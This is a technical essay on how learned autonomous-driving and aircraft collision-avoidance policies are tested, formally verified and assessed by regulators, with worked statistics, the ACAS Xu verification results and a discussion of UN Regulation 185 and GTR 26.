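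The same estimate applies to kinds of failure. Suppose 3,000 random cut-ins produce 12 failures of seven kinds, four of which occur only once. The failure rate is 0.4%, and the policy will fail in a new way in about 4/3,000, or 0.13%, of further cut-ins. Even if the developers repaired all seven kinds without introducing new faults, the policy would still fail in about one in 750 cut-ins. This estimate is rough because it is based on only four failures, but it is more informative than the failure rate alone.

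The estimate requires independent random draws, so it does not apply to scenarios generated by a search, such as DoppelTest's. It also depends on how the tester groups the failures, and it does not measure how serious the unseen ones are. An estimate of unseen scenario types holds only for the kind of place where the tester collected the data. As Hauer and colleagues point out, more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios common in the mountains.

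## What a formal proof adds

Random testing can limit how often a policy fails, but it can't establish that the policy never fails. Formal verification can, for a mathematical model of the system and a stated set of inputs. A proved claim has the form

for every x in X, M(x) satisfies P,

where M is the model, X the set of inputs and P the property. For the cut-in, X might contain every gap from 16 to 50 metres at closing speeds up to 10 m/s, and P might be that the policy keeps its 2 metres. X includes all the values between any two that a tester would try, so a failure confined to gaps between 40 and 41 metres could not escape the proof, provided that M reproduces its cause.

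| Method | Claim | Assumptions | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification, failure found | The system fails in this run | The scenario is valid and the simulator accurate | The same run passes on a track |
| Falsification, no failure found | This search found no failure | None | Nothing, since a later failure is compatible with it |
| Random sampling, no failures | The failure rate is at most 3/n, with 95% confidence | Independent draws, the right traffic, an accurate simulator | A larger sample with a clearly higher rate |
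| Importance sampling | The failure rate is about r | The same, and the sampler reaches every kind of failure | A kind of failure that the sampler missed |
| Input-output proof | For every input in X, the network's output satisfies P | A correct verifier and negligible rounding errors | One input in X that violates P |
| Closed-loop proof | From every starting state in X, the modelled system stays safe for a stated time | The same, and accurate models of the vehicle and of other traffic | One run of the model that becomes unsafe |

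A proof supports the strongest claim in the table, and a single counterexample would refute that claim. If a real car crashed in a situation that a correct proof covers, the proof would still be valid, but the car would differ from the model M.

### Proofs about a single decision

An input-output proof concerns one evaluation of the network. Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Consider a network with one input x, two such neurons and the output

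y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the property is that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes the whole range through the network one step at a time:

1. x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
2. −x also lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1.
3. y is their sum, so it lies between 0 and 2.

The property is true because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1, but this bound is too loose to prove it. The bound allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

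A verifier can fix this by splitting the range. If x is at least 0, the second neuron gives 0, and if x is at most 0, the first neuron gives 0, so y is at most 1 in both cases. Alternatively, the verifier can bound each neuron by a straight line. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which proves the property without a split. The best current verifiers use lines where they are tight enough and split where they are not.

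Splitting on each of 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by translating logic puzzles into networks. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also solve a large family of other hard problems quickly, and nobody knows whether one exists. Particular networks can be much easier to verify. The paper's verifier, also called Reluplex, often had to split on only about 10% of the neurons to settle the rest.

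### Local properties of ACAS Xu

The main test case was ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which tells an aircraft to turn rather than climb or descend. Its lookup table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft computers, so engineers trained 45 small networks to replace it, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The networks score five instructions, either a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The previous instruction and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs.

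| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never chooses "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | All proved |
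| Six properties of single networks, such as turning strongly right when an intruder approaches from the left | 6 | 4 proved, 1 violated, 1 timed out |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total. The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous instruction even when the intruder is far away, and the property was wrong to rule that out. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations.

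### From one decision to a whole encounter

None of these properties requires that the aircraft avoid each other. A network may correctly command a turn but do so too late, or reverse the command ten seconds later. To rule this out, a proof has to cover how the network and vehicle behave over time in a closed loop, which is the purpose of reachability analysis.

Suppose the gap behind a car is between 20 and 22 metres, the closing speed is between 9 and 10 m/s, and an input-output analysis shows that the policy will brake at 5 to 6 m/s² for every combination in this box of values. A tenth of a second later, the gap is between about 19.0 and 21.1 metres and the closing speed between 8.4 and 9.5 m/s. The verifier passes this new box through the network and repeats the calculation. If no box includes a gap below 2 metres, the policy is safe from every starting point in the first box. But both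 ranges have grown slightly, partly because the new box includes combinations that no single run produces. After many steps, the box may have grown enough to include a collision even if no real run does.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions instead. They divided all near mid-air collisions into about 1.27 million small sets of states. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the network would have given the required instruction. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where an encounter begins. If no earlier states remained, the collision set was proved unreachable. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them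 to the network, which left a finite number of inputs to check.

The analysis favoured the system by assuming that sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed instructions immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Even so, it usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and replaying the encounters without rounding also produced near-collisions. In one, the network ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get away. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path. Katz and colleagues had proved local properties of these same networks.

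Random testing can miss rare failures even in a large campaign. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations, drawn uniformly from the operating conditions, for encounters in which the aircraft were also closing vertically. They found about seven near-collisions in all, so at least 93 batches had none. By the 3/n rule, a tester with one of those batches could have claimed a failure rate below two in a million. That claim would have been correct, since the rate was about one in 21 million, but the failures still existed. The backward analysis found some at speeds far outside the range where random testing found any.

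### Current limits

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. In the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for input-output proofs, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding violations in the other 47. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track. It also proved all 18 properties set for the largest network, which had 138 million parameters.

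Network size is a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove, because the set of inputs matters as much as the network. The properties of the 138-million-parameter network concern small changes to a given image, in some cases to a single pixel. In another set of problems, the property is that an indoor object classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The traffic-sign networks have only about one to two million parameters, but no tool proved any of their properties, and α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of 45 problems. In earlier work by Katz and colleagues, proving that small changes to one ACAS Xu input leave the instruction unchanged took 6 seconds, and allowing changes ten times as large increased the time to four hours.

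Closed-loop proofs are still limited to much smaller networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 12 such problems. None of the controllers has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, and none of the vehicles has more than 12 state variables.

| System | Controller | State variables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance when the car ahead slows | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 6 | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
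| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 3 layers of 64 | 12 | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 layers of 64 | 4 | Two tools proved it, in 2 and 7 minutes |
| The same robot, trained to resist input errors | 2 layers of 64 | 4 | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 | 4 | Unsolved |

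The spacecraft looks stable in simulations, but the calculated set of reachable states grows until it is too large to be useful. One tool could prove the docking property only after halving the range of starting speeds.

The car-following proof also covers only a 0.2 m/s range of starting speeds for each car, over five seconds. Covering a 10 m/s range for both cars would take 2,500 such proofs, or about two hours at 3 seconds each, if they all succeeded. This is practical for a few variables, but each additional variable multiplies the number of proofs.

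A safety certificate is a function, often a second neural network, that marks out a region of states. If every state in the region is safe and the system's next step always stays inside, a system that starts there remains safe indefinitely. A verifier can check both conditions as a single input-output problem, with the vehicle's equations built into the network, instead of following the system step by step. Three tools in VNN-COMP settled all 12 problems of this kind, for systems with two to six state variables, proving six certificates and refuting the other six.

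### Between the model and the vehicle

A proof applies to the real vehicle only as far as the model matches the vehicle. Simulation testing has most of the same gaps between model and vehicle, though not always to the same degree.

| Gap | In a proof | In simulation tests | In track tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and other traffic | A few equations | A model, usually more detailed | Real vehicle, staged traffic |
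| Camera input | Pixel changes or a generative model | Rendered images | Real images |
| Requirement | Must be a formula | Usually a formula, but people can watch the runs | The same |
| Arithmetic | Often treated as exact | The test can run the deployed code | The deployed code runs |

The result of a proof can depend on the vehicle model. One competition problem requires a pendulum to settle within half a second. It does if the controller updates its command 20 times a second, as specified, but not if the controller acts continuously, as one tool assumes. In a problem about vertical collision avoidance, the aircraft starts with a vertical speed of −22.5 ft/s, and the pilot may respond to instructions with a range of accelerations. The tools prove the system safe if the pilot always chooses the middle value, but find a collision if the pilot always chooses the worst. Bak and Tran check for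 collisions only once a second, but two aircraft approaching head-on at the highest speeds could cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could, in principle, pass through it between two checks.

Perception is the hardest gap to close, because nobody has a formula for the set of all images that show a car 20 metres ahead. One workaround replaces the camera with a generative network. For an aircraft taxiing controller in VNN-COMP, this network generates the runway image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, and nine tools settled all 60 problems. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If it never learned to produce puddles, the proofs do not apply to a wet taxiway. A simulator that renders no puddles has the same defect,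 which a track test on a wet day avoids.

The requirement can be wrong whether it is tested or proved, as the 35 acceptable violations show. Testing has an advantage here because it produces runs that people can examine, which a successful proof does not. The Michigan researchers, for example, noticed Autoware getting stuck in a roundabout although they had not set out to test for it.

**Floating-point arithmetic** is mainly a problem for proofs. Most verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, but the network on the vehicle rounds each result. When the output is extremely close to the permitted limit, a property may hold in exact arithmetic and fail on the vehicle's computer. Proving the property with a margin larger than the possible rounding error would solve this. Reluplex also rounds its own calculations, and Katz and colleagues say their safeguards do not guarantee a correct answer.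 A test that runs the deployed code on the same hardware and software includes the rounding automatically.

Verifiers can also contain bugs. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and an early prototype did so 955 times. Vibecheck, written over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had no such errors and came second. A stronger safeguard is to have the verifier output its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses a version of the verifier Marabou to test ways of shortening such proofs, on problems that include ACAS Xu.

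### Combining tests and proofs

Failures found by a search can show which claim is worth trying to prove. Many of the near-collisions Bak and Tran found involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so they restricted the aircraft to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. They then proved the system safe under that restriction in 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. The proof holds only for the version that rounds its inputs, so an aircraft would have to carry that version for the proof to apply. The original system still had a near-collision at 964 ft/s.

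Another approach is to prove something about a simple monitor instead of the learned controller. Suppose a monitor checks the gap and closing speed ten times a second and can brake immediately at 6 m/s². The policy may do anything between checks, but the car cannot accelerate by more than 3 m/s², and the car ahead holds its speed. At a closing speed s, the policy may keep control for another tenth of a second if the gap is at least

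2 + (0.1s + 0.015) + (s + 0.3)²/12.

The first term is the required distance, the second is the most the gap can shrink before the next check, and the third is the distance needed to brake after that. At 10 m/s, the limit is 11.9 metres. In the cut-in at 15 metres, the policy alone ends up 1.7 metres from the car ahead. With the monitor, which takes over after 0.4 seconds, the car keeps a gap of 2.7 metres.

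The proof needs a few lines of algebra and holds whatever the network does. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) considers safety nets as a way to certify neural networks. However, the monitor needs a correct measurement of the gap. If it relies on the same learned detector as the policy, a reflection that hides the car from the policy will also hide it from the monitor. A separate radar would help. The monitor could also cause a rear-end collision by braking hard in front of a lorry, which the proof does not address. Testing is still needed to find out how often the monitor intervenes and what happens when it does.

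Proofs can also bound probabilities. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property, given a distribution of inputs. If a verifier proved that inputs with a total probability of 1% violate the property and left another 0.2% undecided, the true probability of a violation would lie between 1% and 1.2%. Unlike an estimate from random runs, these bounds have no sampling error, but they depend just as much on the assumed distribution.

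### Provable probabilistic safety

He et al. argue that developers of complex systems should stop trying to prove that failure is impossible. Developers should instead prove that the failure rate in the operating environment is below a limit θ, then lower θ as the system improves. The paper calls this "provable probabilistic safety". He et al. know of no automated car that has been proved free of crashes on real roads, and they say existing proof methods become too slow or too pessimistic for large networks in varied traffic. They also argue that society accepts other technologies at a low but non-zero risk, citing a limit for aircraft of one failure in a billion flight hours.

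The proposal makes good use of statistics, but it is open to several objections, including the amount of evidence it requires. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below one per billion flight hours takes three billion hours without a failure. Importance sampling can reduce the hours needed, but only by assuming that the sampler misses no important kind of failure.

The guarantee also depends on the probabilities of traffic situations, which a proof for every input in a set does not. He and colleagues rate the two approaches as equally reliable, which seems too generous to the guarantee. As the earlier severity example showed, a 10% error in one parameter of the traffic model can change the failure rate sixfold, and no theorem about sampling corrects that. They require the proof to allow for such errors, but someone still has to justify the size of the allowance with data.

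An average can also hide failures that matter for reasons other than their frequency. An ACAS Xu network that turns an aircraft back into an intruder's path at certain speeds might meet a limit on the overall collision rate, especially if it prevents many more collisions than it causes. An engineer would still want to remove that behaviour, and an operator who regularly flies at those speeds would face a much higher risk than the average.

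These objections are weaker if developers combine both kinds of claim. For a driving policy, they could prove that a monitor keeps the required distance whenever its measurements are correct, and use random tests to put an upper bound on how often the measurements are wrong. If dangerous measurement errors occur in at most one in 100,000 cut-ins and the proof's other assumptions hold, the car fails to keep its distance at most that often, whatever the learned policy does. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take 300,000 random cut-ins without such an error, using either real sensors or a simulation that reproduces their errors.

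## How road-vehicle regulators weigh the evidence

A manufacturer with a proof about its monitor and 300,000 cut-ins without a failure must still persuade someone that the car is fit for public roads. In Europe and Japan, an approval authority examines each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in later if a vehicle violates a standard or has a dangerous defect. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted two closely related texts, one for countries that require approval before sale and one for countries that rely on self-certification. Both require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a driving system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They contain few fixed pass marks, unlike the first international rule for self-driving cars.

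### A pass mark for cut-ins

That first rule was UN Regulation No. 157 (R157), from 2020. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision, at first only up to 60 km/h and later up to 130 km/h. For cut-ins, the original version gives a formula. If the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at the moment of entry is more than

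s/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where s is the closing speed in m/s. Multiplying by s turns this into a distance, s²/12 + 0.35s. The first term is the distance needed to shed the closing speed at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay of 0.35 seconds.

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, R157 requires a vehicle to avoid a collision only if the gap is more than 11.8 metres. The policy in the worked example brakes as hard as R157 assumes but takes half a second to react, so it needs 13.3 metres. It would pass the 15-metre cut-in under R157, although it fails the same cut-in under the 2-metre rule. It would fail R157 at any gap between 11.8 and 13.3 metres. At 10 metres, R157 does not require it to avoid the collision.

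Where no formula applies, the system has to do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. An annex offers models of such a driver as guidance. In one, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that a car is cutting in, 0.75 seconds more to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking at 7.6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by about 21 metres between the driver noticing the other car and matching its speed. A later amendment added a second model, in which the driver starts to slow down gently before the situation becomes an emergency.

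With a formula like this, a tester can calculate which cut-ins the system must handle without a collision, and a collision in any of them shows that the system does not comply. But the formula covers only one manoeuvre on one type of road. City traffic would need many more formulas, and some, such as one for a pedestrian who hesitates at the kerb, would be hard to write.

### European rules for driverless vehicles

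*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that drive in a predefined area, between fixed hubs or in car parks. It divides scenarios into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. An ordinary cut-in is nominal, a cut-in with low sun blinding the camera is critical, and a cut-in after the radar has broken down is a failure scenario.

The manufacturer also has to show that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain (ODD). Because the comparison is of overall risk, a system could handle cut-ins worse than people do and still comply if it were safer in other situations.

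A note in the technical annex suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may propose other measures. By the 3/n rule, showing directly that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death. The EU at first limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving ten hours a day would need five and a half years to accumulate those hours. A manufacturer that wants approval sooner has to argue from simulation, which relies on assumptions about traffic and physics.

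*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit of 1,500 for automated valet parking in March 2026. In return, it requires these systems to drive at no more than 30 km/h and to avoid every collision with anyone or anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in their path ahead. This is realistic at such low speeds because the manufacturer can choose a speed at which the car can always stop. For example, if a child could step out from between parked cars 3 metres ahead, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² must be travelling at about 13 km/h or less to stop in time.

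The amendment also lists test scenarios. In one, testers place an object on the car's path in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or near the top of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can ask for further scenarios. However, the test object is the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies what that is. If the detector misses toddlers and the manufacturer specifies a larger child, the standard test will not reveal the problem, and the authority would have to question the specification to find it.

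### UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for vehicle rules, adopted the two new texts on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 agreement that the United States has signed.

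R185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier date, reporting that the rules would take effect in about a month. GTR 26 has no comparable date. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that has signed the 1998 agreement is expected to start adopting all or part of such a text into national law, or to give notice of why it cannot. Inside Global Tech, in *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), expects the EU to add R185 to its approval rules soon.

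Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that both texts depend more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the record of that meeting.

The provisions on scenarios and coverage show what this means for a test campaign. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, from a company that sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the main ones:

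- The manufacturer describes how it finds and generates nominal, critical and failure scenarios, using recorded data, expert knowledge and random methods.
- It explains how it selected scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable situations, and how it explored their parameters.
- It states the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", including the boundaries of the ODD.
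- The assessor checks whether simulation, track tests and road tests together provide enough coverage to support the claims in the safety case.

The manufacturer therefore proposes both the measure of coverage and the target, which gives it a lot of latitude. In the earlier example, coverage was 78% when measured by the gap and 26% when measured by its inverse, so the same campaign would meet a 75% target by the first measure but not by the second. Besides checking whether the manufacturer met the target, an assessor has to examine why it chose that measure and which cases remain uncovered.

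Under the R185 provisions that Foretellix quotes, a mileage total is not enough without an account of the conditions in which the cars drove. But the provisions list road testing as one of three sources of evidence, so they don't support Foretellix's further conclusion that miles driven do not count as evidence.

Combining simulation, track and road tests can hide untested combinations of conditions. Suppose a manufacturer simulates cut-ins at every gap and closing speed on a dry road, stages 20 gentle cut-ins on a wet track, and drives thousands of miles in the rain without meeting a close cut-in. The evidence includes both close cut-ins and wet roads, but no test combines them.

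The definition of a road user affects which scenarios a manufacturer must cover. In May 2026, Sentient Futures asked the UN experts to include animals in the definition. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and the experts postponed the decision.

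### The draft guidance

A separate guidance document will explain how to apply these provisions. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed that assessors evaluate coverage by the operating environment, the required behaviours, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, and by how these depend on one another. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the proposal, which states in a footnote that none of the four is enough alone. Assessors using this approach would notice the missing wet-road cut-in because they would look at the environment and the type of scenario together.

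Another Commission proposal concerns tests of the fallback response, which is how the system responds to a failure or to reaching the edge of its ODD. It encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios. The revision also removes references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). A manufacturer could still use the 3/n rule to justify running 3,000 tests. But if another manufacturer ran 50 and called them sufficient, the assessor would find no statistical standard in that passage for judging the claim.

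The wording of the guidance may still change. UN experts revised it in September 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). R185 could therefore take effect about two months before its guidance is final.

### Confirmatory tests

Authorities can also run their own tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a Commission proposal that would let the assessor choose scenarios based on the system's design, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. The tests could take place in simulation, and could be inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

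SAE, the engineering society, proposed a narrower purpose for confirmatory tests, which is to check whether the manufacturer's own testing was accurate (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). If the assessor thought scenarios were missing, the manufacturer would have to supply further evidence.

Repeating a small number of tests checks the accuracy of a manufacturer's reported results much better than it measures safety. If an assessor repeats 60 of the manufacturer's track tests, chosen at random, and gets the same verdict every time, at most about 5% of all the track results would come out differently. The same 60 runs could not show that a system fails in fewer than 5% of cases. In simulation, the assessor could repeat 3,000 runs and lower the 5% limit to 0.1%. But repeating them in the manufacturer's simulator would reproduce any errors in its physics or images, so the assessor would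 learn whether the manufacturer reported its results honestly, but little about whether those results hold on the road.

### Reading a safety case

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product has to address. An assessor checks whether the manufacturer has dealt with each one and whether the evidence supports the claims. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk or prescribe particular tests.

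For the driving policy, part of this examination might look as follows.

| Claim | Evidence | What the assessor should ask |
|---|---|---|
| The catalogue contains every relevant kind of cut-in | Crash records, traffic recordings and hazard analysis | How many kinds appeared only once in the latest recordings? |
| The policy fails in at most 0.1% of cut-ins | 3,000 random simulated cut-ins without a failure | Did the other car cut in every time, and how many earlier versions took the same test? |
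| Simulated passes hold on the road | 20 random track tests, all passed | How large an error could 20 tests have missed? |
| The monitor keeps the required distance if the policy fails | A proof | Does the monitor measure the gap with a separate sensor? |

The assessor also has to consider the claims together. As before, after 20 clean track tests, up to 14% of simulated passes could still be misleading, so the limit for the road without the monitor is also about 14%. The confidence level for this road limit is only 90%, because the limits from the simulation and the track each have a 5% chance of being wrong. The manufacturer therefore needs better evidence about the simulator.

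UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that can show after deployment that a claim in the safety case is wrong. Suppose the case claims that dangerous measurement errors occur in at most one in 100,000 cut-ins. If the fleet records five such errors in its first 100,000 cut-ins, the claim is very probably false, because a system that met the limit would have less than a 1 in 250 chance of producing five or more.

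Crashes are too rare to provide such warnings quickly, so regulators are also interested in indicators based on near misses. A European Commission paper from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, tested several on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored highest, at 0.883, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

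These scores are good, but most warnings would still be false alarms. Suppose an indicator flags 80% of stretches with a crash and 20% of those without, and one stretch in 10,000 contains a crash. Only about one flagged stretch in 2,500 would contain a crash. The indicator could show that a new software version follows other cars more closely than the last one, but it could not provide a crash rate.

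### The place of formal proof

The R185 provisions that Foretellix quotes list three sources of evidence, all of them tests, and don't mention formal proof. Under UL 4600, the manufacturer chooses the method. A safety case can contain any evidence that supports a claim, so it could include the proof about the monitor.

A proof could also support a claim of coverage, since it applies to every gap in its stated range. The assessor would then have to examine the model behind the proof. The EU's questions about a simulator's assumptions, limits and agreement with measurements apply equally to the equations in a proof.

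Open-ended requirements are harder to prove than to test. A verifier could use the cut-in formula from R157 almost unchanged. But the manufacturer would first have to turn a requirement to drive like a competent and careful human into a formula, and the proof would then apply only to that formula. A tester can at least ask experienced drivers to judge the recorded runs.

### American objections

Replies to the draft of GTR 26, which NHTSA published for comment in January 2026, show where US law is hard to reconcile with a safety case that an authority reviews before sale.

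The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers, supported adoption but had serious reservations about applying the text in the United States. American safety standards have to be objective and measurable, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether a vehicle complies. The Alliance argued that several provisions in the draft fail this test:

- The system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, but the draft gives no baseline for such a driver and no method of comparison.
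- Its driving must not cause collisions, which the Alliance considers unachievable because sensors can be obscured and other people behave unpredictably.
- Manufacturers must address reasonably foreseeable situations, but the draft does not specify how many scenarios are enough. The Alliance warned that this creates "an infinite test space".

It recommended using the absence of unreasonable risk as the standard for now, which it considers more workable. But this standard still leaves the problem of measurement. The EU defines unreasonable risk by comparison with manually driven vehicles, so an assessor there still needs a human baseline. In the United States, NHTSA mostly decides what counts as unreasonable through investigations after vehicles are on the road.

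The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) also asked for objective criteria, but wanted them so that NHTSA could hold manufacturers to account. It supported safety cases only if NHTSA or outside experts evaluate them independently, and warned that they could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wanted manufacturers to report how many miles their systems drive, because crash counts mean little without mileage.

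Both organisations therefore want clearer measures, but they disagree about who should examine the evidence and when. The Alliance objects to review before deployment because NHTSA lacks the legal authority, delays could hold back safer technology, and no country yet has the expertise to assess safety cases in such depth. It prefers document audits and enforcement after deployment.

The argument about expertise is weaker than the concern about delay. An authority that cannot judge a safety case before deployment will find it just as hard to audit the same document later. It will have road data by then, but data on rare failures may take years to accumulate, and the public bears the risk in the meantime. Delaying approval of a system that really is safer than human drivers, however, means that crashes it would have prevented still happen.

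The United States has not yet chosen an approval system. In July 2026, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on verification and validation methods. It will take comments until July 2027. Congress has also considered the SELF DRIVE Act. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety in January, objected that the bill's discussion draft would allow companies to deploy vehicles commercially without even a minimal federal safety evaluation.

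### Evidence without fixed pass marks

The strongest reason to leave pass marks unspecified is that automated vehicles differ so much. A test suited to a motorway lorry reveals little about a shuttle that shares a square with pedestrians. In a report on low-speed automated vehicles in the UK, the engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) advised against prescriptive approval because the technology was changing fast and no standard method of safety assurance existed. It proposed that manufacturers submit a safety case report instead, so that they could use different methods and the regulator could still examine the results.

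Fixed tests also become less informative once developers train for them. If manufacturers know that the authority will stage cut-ins at 15, 20 and 30 metres, a learned policy may do very well at those distances without improving at 40.

Approvals are hard to compare when the rules leave pass marks to each authority. One authority might accept 50 simulated cut-ins and another might require 3,000, and under the 1958 agreement, other countries would generally recognise both approvals. Countries may respond by adding detail of their own. China's representative told UN experts in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. The added detail could make the evidence clearer in China, but it would reduce the uniformity that the UN texts are meant to create.

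An authority could set the statistical standard without fixing the test cases in advance. For example, it could require 95% confidence that a system fails in at most one in 1,000 cut-ins of a stated kind, and draw 3,000 cases at random after the manufacturer has frozen the software. The manufacturer could not train on those cases, and every authority would apply the same limit. The authorities would still have to agree on a traffic distribution and a credible simulator. R185 already calls for manufacturers to state metrics and targets, so a manufacturer could adopt such a standard voluntarily.

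The US public also seems to favour definite tests. In a survey that Consumer Reports cites, 79% of adults supported a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as human drivers do. Such a test would address a common weakness of learned systems, but a small fixed set of objects would have the same drawback as a fixed set of cut-ins.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the drafting of R185. A British paper from September 2026 lists requirements that have no matching instructions for the assessor, so nobody is clearly told to check that manufacturers meet them. It also lists instructions that match no requirement, which means an assessor might reject a safety case for lacking something the regulation doesn't require.

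### Learned systems and later updates

R185 applies to both hand-written and learned systems, but regulators have started to discuss whether learned ones need their own requirements. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN working group to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. In its paper, Japan listed advantages such as flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. It also raised concerns that assessors have little insight into how such a system reaches a decision, that results can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash.

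Poor reproducibility would directly affect confirmatory tests. If a controller passes the same cut-in test nine times in ten, an assessor who repeats the test once has a 10% chance of seeing a failure that the manufacturer never saw, even if neither made a mistake.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group's mandate provides for at least two rounds of amendments to R185 and GTR 26, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029.

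The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through manufacturers' internal processes, including how they manage data, develop and validate models, and control changes. One aim is to avoid requiring a new approval for every model update. This would suit developers who retrain their systems often, but the old version passing its tests does not show that the new one would pass. If authorities no longer examined each update, they would rely on the manufacturer to repeat the tests and withhold any version that failed.

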